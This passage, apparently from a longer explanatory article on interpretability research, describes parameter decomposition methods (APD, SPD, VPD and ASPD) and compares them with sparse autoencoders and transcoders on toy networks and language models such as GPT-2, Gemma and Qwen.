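Braun and colleagues first tried APD on Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition. When only one input feature is active, the network uses only that feature's column of the weight matrix, so each column should be a separate mechanism. With five features in two dimensions, APD recovered all five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between the components and the true columns. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the average was 0.996. SVD could have found at most two parts in the first model and ten in the second.

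The components pointed in the right directions but were too short, averaging 89 and 94 per cent of the true lengths. The researchers suspect this happens because the simplicity loss conflicts with the loss for matching the output, much as an L1 penalty causes shrinkage in SAEs. The smaller network was also harder to decompose. It needed a different way of calculating the attributions, and training often went wrong.

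The second network has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero at any one time, and has to compute

$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for each of them. The inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions. The residual connection carries each $x_i$ to the output, so the MLP has to supply 100 ReLU functions, but it has only 50 neurons. The researchers call this compressed computation. In the trained network, each function involves several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several functions.

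The researchers measured each of these shared neurons' contributions by multiplying how strongly it responds to an input by how strongly it affects the matching output. APD found a component for each of the 100 inputs, and the neurons' contributions in each component resembled those in the original network but were again too small. The researchers gave APD 130 components because some become inactive during training, as SAE latents do.

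Next they removed half of the components at a time. The output usually changed little as long as they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those components. However, some components also helped compute the output for a second input, and removing one of them caused a large error whenever that second input was active.

The third network does the same task with its neurons divided between two MLPs, 25 in each. The computation for one input uses neurons in both layers, so decomposing a single matrix can't recover it as one component. APD again found components that matched single inputs, with weights from both MLPs. More components handled two inputs than in the one-layer network.

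These results took a lot of tuning. They are especially sensitive to the number of components that APD keeps per batch, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real network. If APD keeps more components than there are mechanisms in use, training spreads one mechanism over several components.

### How components differ from SAE latents

An SAE latent is active when the encoder's output passes a threshold, while an APD component is active when it has a large estimated effect on the network's output. Braun and colleagues describe components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm", whereas SAE latents represent properties of the input. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. A latent for "cat or car" would then count as a feature only if the network had weights that specifically handled cats and cars together.

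They also argue that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. APD's components have to sum to the network's weights, so APD can't add narrower components as freely as an SAE can add latents. If a layer applies one linear map to every input, a transcoder could split that map into thousands of special cases, but APD should return it as one component.

APD needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the part of the network it decomposes. If the number of components grew in proportion to the number of weights $N$, the memory needed would grow as $N^2$. The researchers considered APD suitable only for toy models.

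### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this procedure in June of the same year. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one components:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each component reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. It takes far less memory than an APD component. The number of components can exceed the rank of the matrix, so SPD can represent the three mechanisms in the triangle example. SPD needs no simplicity loss because every component already has rank one. To find a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers, researchers have to group the rank-one components afterwards.

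SPD doesn't fix the number of active components in advance either. For each component and input, it learns a score $g_c(x)$ from 0 to 1, called the component's causal importance. The score shows how much of the component one can remove without changing the output: any amount at 0, up to 5 per cent at 0.95, and none at 1. Each component has a tiny neural network that predicts this score from $v_c \cdot a$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix.

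During training, SPD multiplies every component by a random number between its causal importance and 1:

$$W'(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c \sim \text{Uniform}(g_c(x), 1).$$

It then runs the network with these weights and trains both the components and the scores so that the output matches the original's. It also runs a version of this test that replaces one matrix at a time, because randomly changing every matrix at once gives a noisy signal. Another loss pushes the scores towards zero, since otherwise a score of 1 for every component would always pass the test.

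In the triangle example with the input $d_2$, the component for feature 2 has a causal importance of 1, because removing any of it lowers the output. The other two components have a causal importance of 0, because whatever fraction of them remains, they add nothing positive to the output and the ReLU removes any negative contribution.

The random amounts prevent a kind of false solution. Suppose a connection in the original network has strength 0, and a decomposition represents it as the sum of two components, $+1$ and $-1$. If training always removed unimportant components completely, it could remove the negative one and use the positive one for a computation that the original network doesn't contain. Leaving a random amount of the negative component in place makes the connection's strength, and therefore the output, vary from run to run, which training penalises.

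The scores also replace APD's gradient-based attributions, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider a poor approximation of the effect of removing a component. Random removal tests that effect directly. Even a component with a score of 0 usually stays partly on, so it still receives gradients that can correct mistakes, whereas in APD only the selected components receive gradients.

### An identity matrix and a corrected result

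SPD recovered the columns in both toy models of superposition almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and average lengths of 99 and 101 per cent of the true ones. The shrinkage disappeared because SPD penalises the causal importance scores rather than the size of the weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested the claim about feature splitting by placing an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, in the middle of the toy model. In the version with five features in two dimensions, SPD found five components for the first matrix and two for the identity. In the version with ten dimensions, it found ten for the identity, although 40 features pass through it. APD failed to find the mechanisms in these networks.

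The triangle shows why the identity doesn't split into one component per feature. We can write it as

$$I = \tfrac23\left(d_1 d_1^\top + d_2 d_2^\top + d_3 d_3^\top\right),$$

but for the input $d_1$, the first component gives only $\tfrac23 d_1$, and the other two supply the missing third. The network would need all three components on every input, so two perpendicular ones are better. An SAE trained on these activations should instead look for three feature directions. Those features are real, but the identity matrix has no separate mechanism for each.

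In the compressed computation network, SPD split the matrix that reads into the MLP into 100 components, one for each input, which matches APD's result. The two methods differed on the matrix that writes the MLP's output. APD again found about one component per input, whereas SPD found 50 components that were active together on almost every input, which makes them parts of a single rank-50 component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because the number of active components was poorly chosen.

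The correction shows that "ground truth" is uncertain even in a toy network. The researchers knew the task but not which mechanisms the network used to produce its output. APD's decomposition had looked sensible and performed fairly well in the removal tests.

SPD's result also depends on how heavily it weights the loss for low causal importance. With too much weight, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one component per input, which it avoids when the weight is suitable. The scores of the main components then fell well below 1 and the reconstruction became worse, which gives some warning that the weight is wrong. With too little weight, several components became active for one input. SPD is less sensitive to its settings than APD, but researchers still have to choose this weight well.

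SPD also decomposed the compressed computation network with two MLPs and a new version with three MLPs, 51 neurons and 102 inputs. It found that the computation for each input was spread over the layers, and it grouped all the output matrices into a single large component. APD had struggled with more than two layers. However, SPD's results varied with the random seed. The researchers also knew which rank-one components belonged together, so the experiments didn't test whether a method could find those groups on its own.

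### What the compressed computation network computes

Other researchers soon questioned whether this network really uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The simplest alternative is for the network to compute 50 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. For an active input, ignoring a ReLU gives an average squared error of $\tfrac16$, so ignoring half of them gives $\tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083$ per input. The trained network's error is lower, about 0.06, which seemed to mean that it computes all 100 functions by sharing neurons.

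Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another reason for the advantage. The inputs enter the residual stream along random directions that aren't exactly orthogonal, so each output contains a small mixture of the other inputs. The MLP can reduce the error by cancelling part of this mixture. The network's advantage grew with the strength of the mixing, up to a point, and vanished without it. When the team took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its error quickly rose to at least that of the simple alternative.

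The decompositions could still be correct. A method only has to explain the network as it is, including whatever the network does about the mixing, and the removal tests show that many components specialise in one input. But the network was meant to be a test with a known answer, and Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully work out how it operates. Braun's team had already chosen the cautious term "compressed computation" because they couldn't establish whether the network was computing in superposition.

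In 2026, another group built a version that seems to share neurons in the intended way. They removed the residual connection, which removes the mixing, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only half of the functions. The fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily, and with it the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, though its outputs were slightly too small.

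Each input in this network activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and the sets overlap. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the one for the second input. They plan to test parameter decomposition methods on this network, which would be a better-understood case of computation with shared neurons.

### Small transformers

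The networks so far process each input as a whole, but a transformer processes a sequence of tokens, and a component's importance at one token can depend on the others. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for "manager" than the first. SPD's original importance scores depend only on the activation at one position, so they could treat the two words alike. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, added a small attention network so that the scores can depend on the whole sequence.

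They tested this in November 2025 on a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A special token appears twice in the input, at a random position and at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first appearance. In the first layer of the expected solution, the token to be copied attends to the special token just before it. In the second layer, the final special token attends to the token that now carries this information and copies it. Attention heads that continue a repeated pattern in this way are called induction heads.

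SPD recovered both steps. It found a single rank-one component for each query and key matrix in the two layers and for the first layer's value matrix, which determines what information the head passes on. The second layer's value matrix had 11 components, of which about five were active at the token to be copied. Christensen and Smith think it needs several because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. With only the important components, the transformer made almost the same predictions as the original. Its first-layer attention pattern matched less well, perhaps because most positions there have no effect on the answer.

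They also decomposed GPT-2 small, using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so few examples, most of the model's weights aren't needed, and training can use them for a new computation. For example, a few components in the last layer could produce "golf" while every other component received a score of 0. To discourage this, the researchers replaced only a random selection of layers with their decomposed versions at each training step and kept the original weights in the rest. A new computation then can't rely on the other layers being decomposed.

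SPD found 96 active components. This count understates the computation, because an attention head with no active query or key components still runs, spreading its attention evenly. In the first MLP, two components were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods". Removing these components' directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on most of 100 other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

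Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores the link from athlete to sport. The components might instead help the model recognise the names. The question about golf doesn't distinguish these explanations, because its prompt doesn't contain the name "Woods". Asking for other facts about Woods and Bryant would be a better test. If the components store only the link to a sport, the model should still recall those facts after the components are removed.

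## A language model decomposed by weights and by activations

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split nearly all the weight matrices of a small language model into rank-one components, then trained transcoders on the same model for comparison. Their study is probably the most complete direct comparison so far between parts of a model's weights and parts of its activations.

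The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, trained on the Pile. The team left out the matrix used both to embed tokens and to score the next token, and decomposed the other 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million weights. They allowed 38,912 components, of which 9,972 stayed in use. The model needs an average of 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, at each token position. A component of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers and a component of an attention matrix has 1,536, so 205 components contain at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3 per cent of the number of decomposed weights.

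Some matrices need fewer components than they have dimensions. The value and output matrices in the second layer's attention block each had 1,024 components available, compared with the residual stream's 768 dimensions, but only 226 and 97, respectively, stayed in use.

### What adversarial ablation adds

The team's earlier method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), checks that components are unimportant by leaving random amounts of them in place. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also uses gradient ascent to search for the amounts that move the model's output furthest from the original, within the range set by each component's causal importance score. Training then changes the components and their scores to reduce that difference. Starting a new search at every training step would take a lot of compute, so the team carries the amounts over from one step to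 the next and updates them three times per step.

Random tests can miss a problem that a targeted search could find. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant components each shift the score of one token by 1, half of them upwards and half downwards. With all of them in place, the shifts cancel. When a random fraction of each is kept, the net shift is typically about 3. A search that keeps only the 50 upward shifts changes the score by 50, and random sampling would almost never find that combination.

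The team wants this stricter test so that explanations of single inputs can be combined. If a researcher knows which components the model needs on each of two texts, the two sets together should work on both, so the components for the second text must not disrupt the output on the first. The team gives the counterexample of a decomposition with a separate component for every training text, each of which reproduces the model's output on that text alone. Keeping only the component for the current text would reconstruct the output perfectly, but a researcher would learn nothing from the components about how the model works. The test rules out this decomposition because leaving the other components partly on would ruin the output.

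This kind of cheating is a practical concern because the network that predicts the importance scores is large. It takes in the inputs to all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers per position, and has an internal width of 2,048. If one linear map leads from the inputs to the internal layer and another leads from there to the scores, these maps alone have about 136 million weights, twice as many as the language model. Such a network could do much of the predicting itself by choosing which components to keep. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training directly for good reconstruction with only the important components makes it almost perfect, but that this would not mean the decomposition captured more of the model's computation.

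But complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. The 100 small shifts in the example could be interference from parts of the network that are almost unrelated to the input, and a long enough search can always align them. The team has not settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest testing the removals that researchers would actually want to make.

VPD also adds a penalty on components that the model needs often, because rank one is not always simple enough. Two mechanisms that write the same direction $u$ can merge into a single rank-one component:

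$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top.$$

The new penalty is proportional to $f \log_2(1+f)$ for a component that is fully important at $f$ positions in a batch. Two components that are each fully important at 100 positions total about 1,332, while one merged component that is fully important at all 200 gives about 1,530. The penalty is therefore lower when the two mechanisms stay separate.

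### How much of the model the components reproduce

The team measured the model's average loss per token with different parts of the decomposition in place:

| What remains in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important components and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Components with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
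| Components with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each component scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which that model had the same loss. The loss of 2.72 only shows that the components add up to nearly the original weights. The rows below it report tests of whether a few components are enough. Keeping just those with any importance raises perplexity from about 15 to 19, which is noticeably worse, though this cuts down all 24 matrices at once.

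Bushnaq and colleagues compare these percentages favourably with the 10 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported after replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4. The comparison is loose, because a tenth of GPT-4's training is very different from a tenth of a 67-million-parameter model's.

The results are worse when the removals are chosen adversarially. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and some of the text the model generated still made sense. The divergence rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components are therefore essential to the output. The researchers don't expect the divergence to stay low in an arbitrarily long search, but they think a better search method during training could make the decomposition substantially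 more robust.

### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, which cover one MLP each, and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can also write to the outputs of later MLPs. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss increased for a given number of active parts.

VPD increased the loss less at the same sparsity, whether the researchers counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP output, or how many numbers the active parts contain in total. They used three counts because the parts are difficult to count fairly. A VPD component in an MLP has 3,840 numbers while a per-layer latent has 1,536, and VPD needs components from two matrices to describe one MLP.

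Much of this advantage may come from the training objectives. VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, which the comparison also measures, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each MLP's output, including details that may not affect the predictions. VPD's clear advantage disappeared when the team trained and tested the methods on the same objectives. However, the transcoders still did well mainly on the objective they were trained for, while VPD's performance dropped less when the test objective differed from the training objective.

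VPD also trained on about 26 times as many tokens as the transcoders. It ran for 400,000 steps, each on 64 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13 billion tokens, while the transcoders trained on 500 million. The transcoders may not have needed more, but without longer runs it's hard to know how much of the remaining difference comes from the methods.

The researchers compared interpretability with an intruder test, in which a language model has to pick out the one text on which a component is inactive from several on which it is active. VPD components scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions, but only when causal importances below 0.1 were ignored. Including them lowered VPD's scores drastically, so VPD components, like many SAE latents, are harder to interpret when they are weakly active. Ignoring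 these low importances is reasonable, because removing the corresponding components raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

The strongest result for VPD concerns feature splitting. When the team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many components available, the number in use, the sparsity and the reconstruction quality barely changed. The transcoders used more latents when their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000, and the team confirmed that the extra latents came from splitting old ones. VPD had spare components available and a frequency penalty that rewards splitting, so the stable count is good evidence that the removal tests prevent it. The count still depends on other settings. If the frequency penalty is too weak, VPD finds fewer components, each with several unrelated meanings.

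### Attention components that span several heads

Researchers usually study attention heads one at a time, but VPD decomposes the query weights of all six heads in each of the model's attention layers together. A single component therefore reads one direction from the residual stream and can write to the queries of every head. Most query and key components have some weight in every head. That alone doesn't show that the heads work together, so the team looked at what pairs of components do.

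If we leave out the effect of distance between tokens, the matrix that determines where head $h$ attends is

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_c\,\big(u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h\big)\,v_{c'}^\top,$$

where $c$ runs over query components, $c'$ over key components, and $u^h$ is the part of a component's write direction that belongs to head $h$. The attention score is thus a sum of contributions from pairs. The second layer has 15 query components and 48 key components in use, which gives 720 pairs per head.

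One pair is active on almost every token and makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing its query component greatly reduced attention to recent positions, while removing any other query component had little effect. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a "previous token head". This model has one, but it places only about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and other heads also attend to that token.

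The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last syntactic boundary, at distances that differ between heads. Information about that boundary's position could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

A third example shows that a component can respond strongly to an input and still have little effect on the output. One query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is a problem". When the earlier word is "she", no key component matches the query component, so it hardly changes the attention. This mechanism is crude, since a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. It works mainly through one attention head and partly through a second, so not every behaviour is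 spread across the whole layer.

These are a few behaviours the team chose to study in one layer. The removal experiment gives causal evidence for the first pair, while the account of the other two is based mostly on the weights and attention patterns in example texts.

### Six components or 150

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues used two methods to look for the components behind this prediction.

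They first searched for a small set of components that still predicts "her" when all the others are removed, and found that six were enough. Four of them pass the princess's gender to the next position, and the other two detect "lost" and favour a pronoun such as "her". With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. When the researchers left harmful amounts of the other components in place, it fell below 0.0005.

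When the set had to withstand such adversarial tests, the search kept 150 components, and the probability under adversarial removal was 0.443. The six components can produce the right word, but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress other predictions. If a circuit predicts the answer more confidently than the full model does, that suggests something is missing.

A prompt that requires a closing angle bracket gave a similar result, with 14 components in the simple circuit and 158 in the stricter one. In the original model, removing the second layer's attention output at the final position lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. But in a version that keeps only the 158 components, the same removal leaves the probability near 1. Testing a circuit on its own can therefore hide how much the full model depends on a step.

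The team thinks this problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by removing everything outside a chosen set. Masiak and colleagues tested adapter circuits for sufficiency this way, by setting all the other latents to zero.

The stricter circuits are harder to interpret. The researchers traced only the strongest paths through the 150 components and did not try to explain the rest. They estimated the links between components from gradients. These estimates can understate a link through an attention head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token. The graph shows which components influence which others, but it isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

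### Rewriting emoticons

VPD components are parts of the model's real weights, so researchers can edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit had to depend on context, because changing what follows every colon would damage ordinary text.

Six components in the third layer's MLP respond to the first character of an emoticon but respond little to the same character elsewhere. Replacing one component's write direction with the direction that raises the score of "o" changes which token it promotes, but it still responds to the same inputs.

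For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" and leave the surrounding text unchanged. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but more on other text. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit in both places.

The researchers call the example "cherry picked" because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons. The edit needed no training examples, which could help when labelled data are scarce, but the decomposition had already required training on billions of tokens.

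### Components tied to activation features

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Tue Cao, Lisiane Pruinelli and My Thai tested VPD on larger models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They argue that a weight matrix can be split in too many ways for the weights alone to identify the right split, and that activations can narrow the choice.

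ASPD trains an SAE and a set of rank-one components together, with one component for each latent. An encoder reads the residual stream $r$ and produces sparse latent values $s_c$. These values help to rebuild $r$, as in an ordinary SAE, and also determine which components are on. For a weight matrix $W$ with input $x$, the reconstructed output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c\,:\,s_c > 0} (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c.$$

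Training reduces the error in $r$ and the difference between $\hat{y}$ and the true output $Wx$. A component acts only where its activation feature is present, so people can look up its meaning. The method also learns from the matrix's own output, while VPD learns from the model's final predictions, which may be many layers away.

However, ASPD drops two of VPD's conditions. The components don't have to add up to $W$, and training never tests the output with unneeded components left partly on. For example, suppose $W$ is the identity matrix and each input contains just one of the three features from the first section, whose directions lie in a plane. ASPD can use the components $d_1 d_1^\top$, $d_2 d_2^\top$ and $d_3 d_3^\top$, each switched on by its own feature. For the input $d_1$, only the first is on, and the output is exactly $d_1$. Both training errors are zero, yet the three components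 add up to 1.5 times the identity.

SPD, by contrast, found only as many components for each identity matrix as the matrix has dimensions. In this example, ASPD's components would describe the features that pass through the matrix rather than separate mechanisms inside it.

Cao and colleagues tried adding the two conditions to a transcoder version of their method, and most of its results got worse. They left both out of ASPD, although they think the removal condition may still help prevent feature splitting and make edits more independent.

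### The test on Gemma and Qwen

The researchers decomposed an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B, using 2 billion tokens for each. In their intruder test, a language model was given four examples from one component and one from another and had to identify the intruder, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

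| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with an added loss on the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD was at chance on Gemma and close to it on Qwen. Its Gemma components were also highly redundant: for any two components, an average of 44 per cent of the distinct tokens that activated either one activated both, compared with 3 per cent for ASPD. Giving VPD a training signal at the matrix's own output helped only slightly, so the matrix's distance from the final predictions can't fully explain the poor results.

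Goodfire's filter for weak activity ignores causal importances of 0.1 or less. With this filter, VPD's score on GPT-2, the smallest model, rose to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder version's. It rose only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen.

These runs may not show VPD at its best. Cao and colleagues trained it themselves, on one matrix at a time and with less than a sixth of the data that Goodfire used. They also used the same loss weights for all three models, whereas Goodfire says the importance penalty and learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model. The importance penalty is less likely to explain the results, because a version that adjusted it automatically did no better. The heavy overlap on Gemma could still come from a training run that went wrong. The results show that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but a better-tuned run might do much better.

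Each team reports favourable results for its own method. Goodfire trained the transcoders it compared with VPD, and the ASPD team trained VPD for its own comparison. An independent group would need to tune both methods on the same matrix and repeat the tests to separate the quality of the methods from the skill and effort behind each run.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether removing components from the weights mainly affects a chosen SAE latent. They trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output, chose a latent, and removed the components with the largest estimated effect on it. On Qwen, removing the selected ASPD components produced a change 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen latent as removing random ones. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

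The absolute figures are less impressive. On Qwen, with ASPD, only 5.3 per cent of the total change in the SAE's latents fell on the chosen latent, compared with 5.0 per cent for the transcoder version and 2.0 per cent for VPD. The test also favours components that resemble SAE latents, so a real mechanism that affects many latents at once would score badly.

### Is a transcoder a parameter decomposition?

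Cao and colleagues claim that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. Suppose the direction that a component reads is also the direction that decides whether it is on. The component is then active when $v_c \cdot x$ is positive, and the output becomes

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c\,:\,v_c \cdot x > 0} (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c = \sum_c \text{ReLU}(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c.$$

This is the equation for a transcoder without biases, where $v_c$ is the encoder direction and $u_c$ is the decoder direction. ASPD is more general because the encoder that switches a component on can differ from the direction the component reads.

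The algebra is correct, but the claim depends on a broad definition of parameter decomposition. Under Goodfire's definition, the parts have to add up to the original weights, and a transcoder's parts usually don't. The equation also describes a transcoder for one weight matrix, but researchers more often train transcoders to replace a whole MLP, including its nonlinearity, and then there is no single matrix to decompose.

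Of the two larger models, separating the two directions helped only on Gemma, where ASPD scored 0.62 and the transcoder version 0.29. On Qwen, the two methods were about equal. Many of the transcoder's components on Gemma fired on very few, unrelated tokens. The researchers suspect that the activations inside an MLP contain too little information for the encoder, which is why ASPD's encoder reads the residual stream instead.

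### Names traced through the weights of GPT-2

The researchers then applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and returned to indirect object identification, using the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved, but not which parts of their weights perform the task.

To link two components, the team took the first component's average write strength at positions where the second is active, and multiplied it by the inner product of the first's write direction and the second's read direction. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues' failed test of single directions, this score uses only combinations that occur in real text, but it is approximate because it omits the normalisation between layers.

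In a layer 3 head that detects repeated tokens, the team found an output component that fires on repeated names. In a layer 5 induction head, a query component for names pairs with a key component for tokens that follow a name. Deleting this pair from the weights eliminated the head's induction pattern. Both heads feed a layer 8 head that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Deleting one query-key pair from the layer 8 head greatly weakened attention from the final "to" back to the second "John". That head's output influences the later heads that attend to "Mary".

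The team also tested some of these labels on artificial prompts. On shuffled repetitions of random tokens, the repeated-token component in layer 3 responded more selectively than any other output component in its layer.

The account has gaps. The researchers used the published circuit as a guide, so they didn't have to discover which heads mattered. They studied one prompt and measured the effect of their edits on attention patterns, not on the final answer. They found no component specific to "Mary" in the head they examined closely. The components there favour women's names and suppress men's, which would separate Mary from John but not from Anna. Some components had very similar meanings, which the researchers say could be feature splitting, the problem that VPD's removal tests are meant to prevent.

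### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also make weights easier to read by training the model differently. In a weight-sparse transformer, training keeps most of the weights at zero, so each neuron or attention head has few connections to explain. *Weights Read and Write Features* lists *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues, among the studies that build interpretable structure into the weights. The approach requires training a new model, so it can't explain the weights of an existing one.
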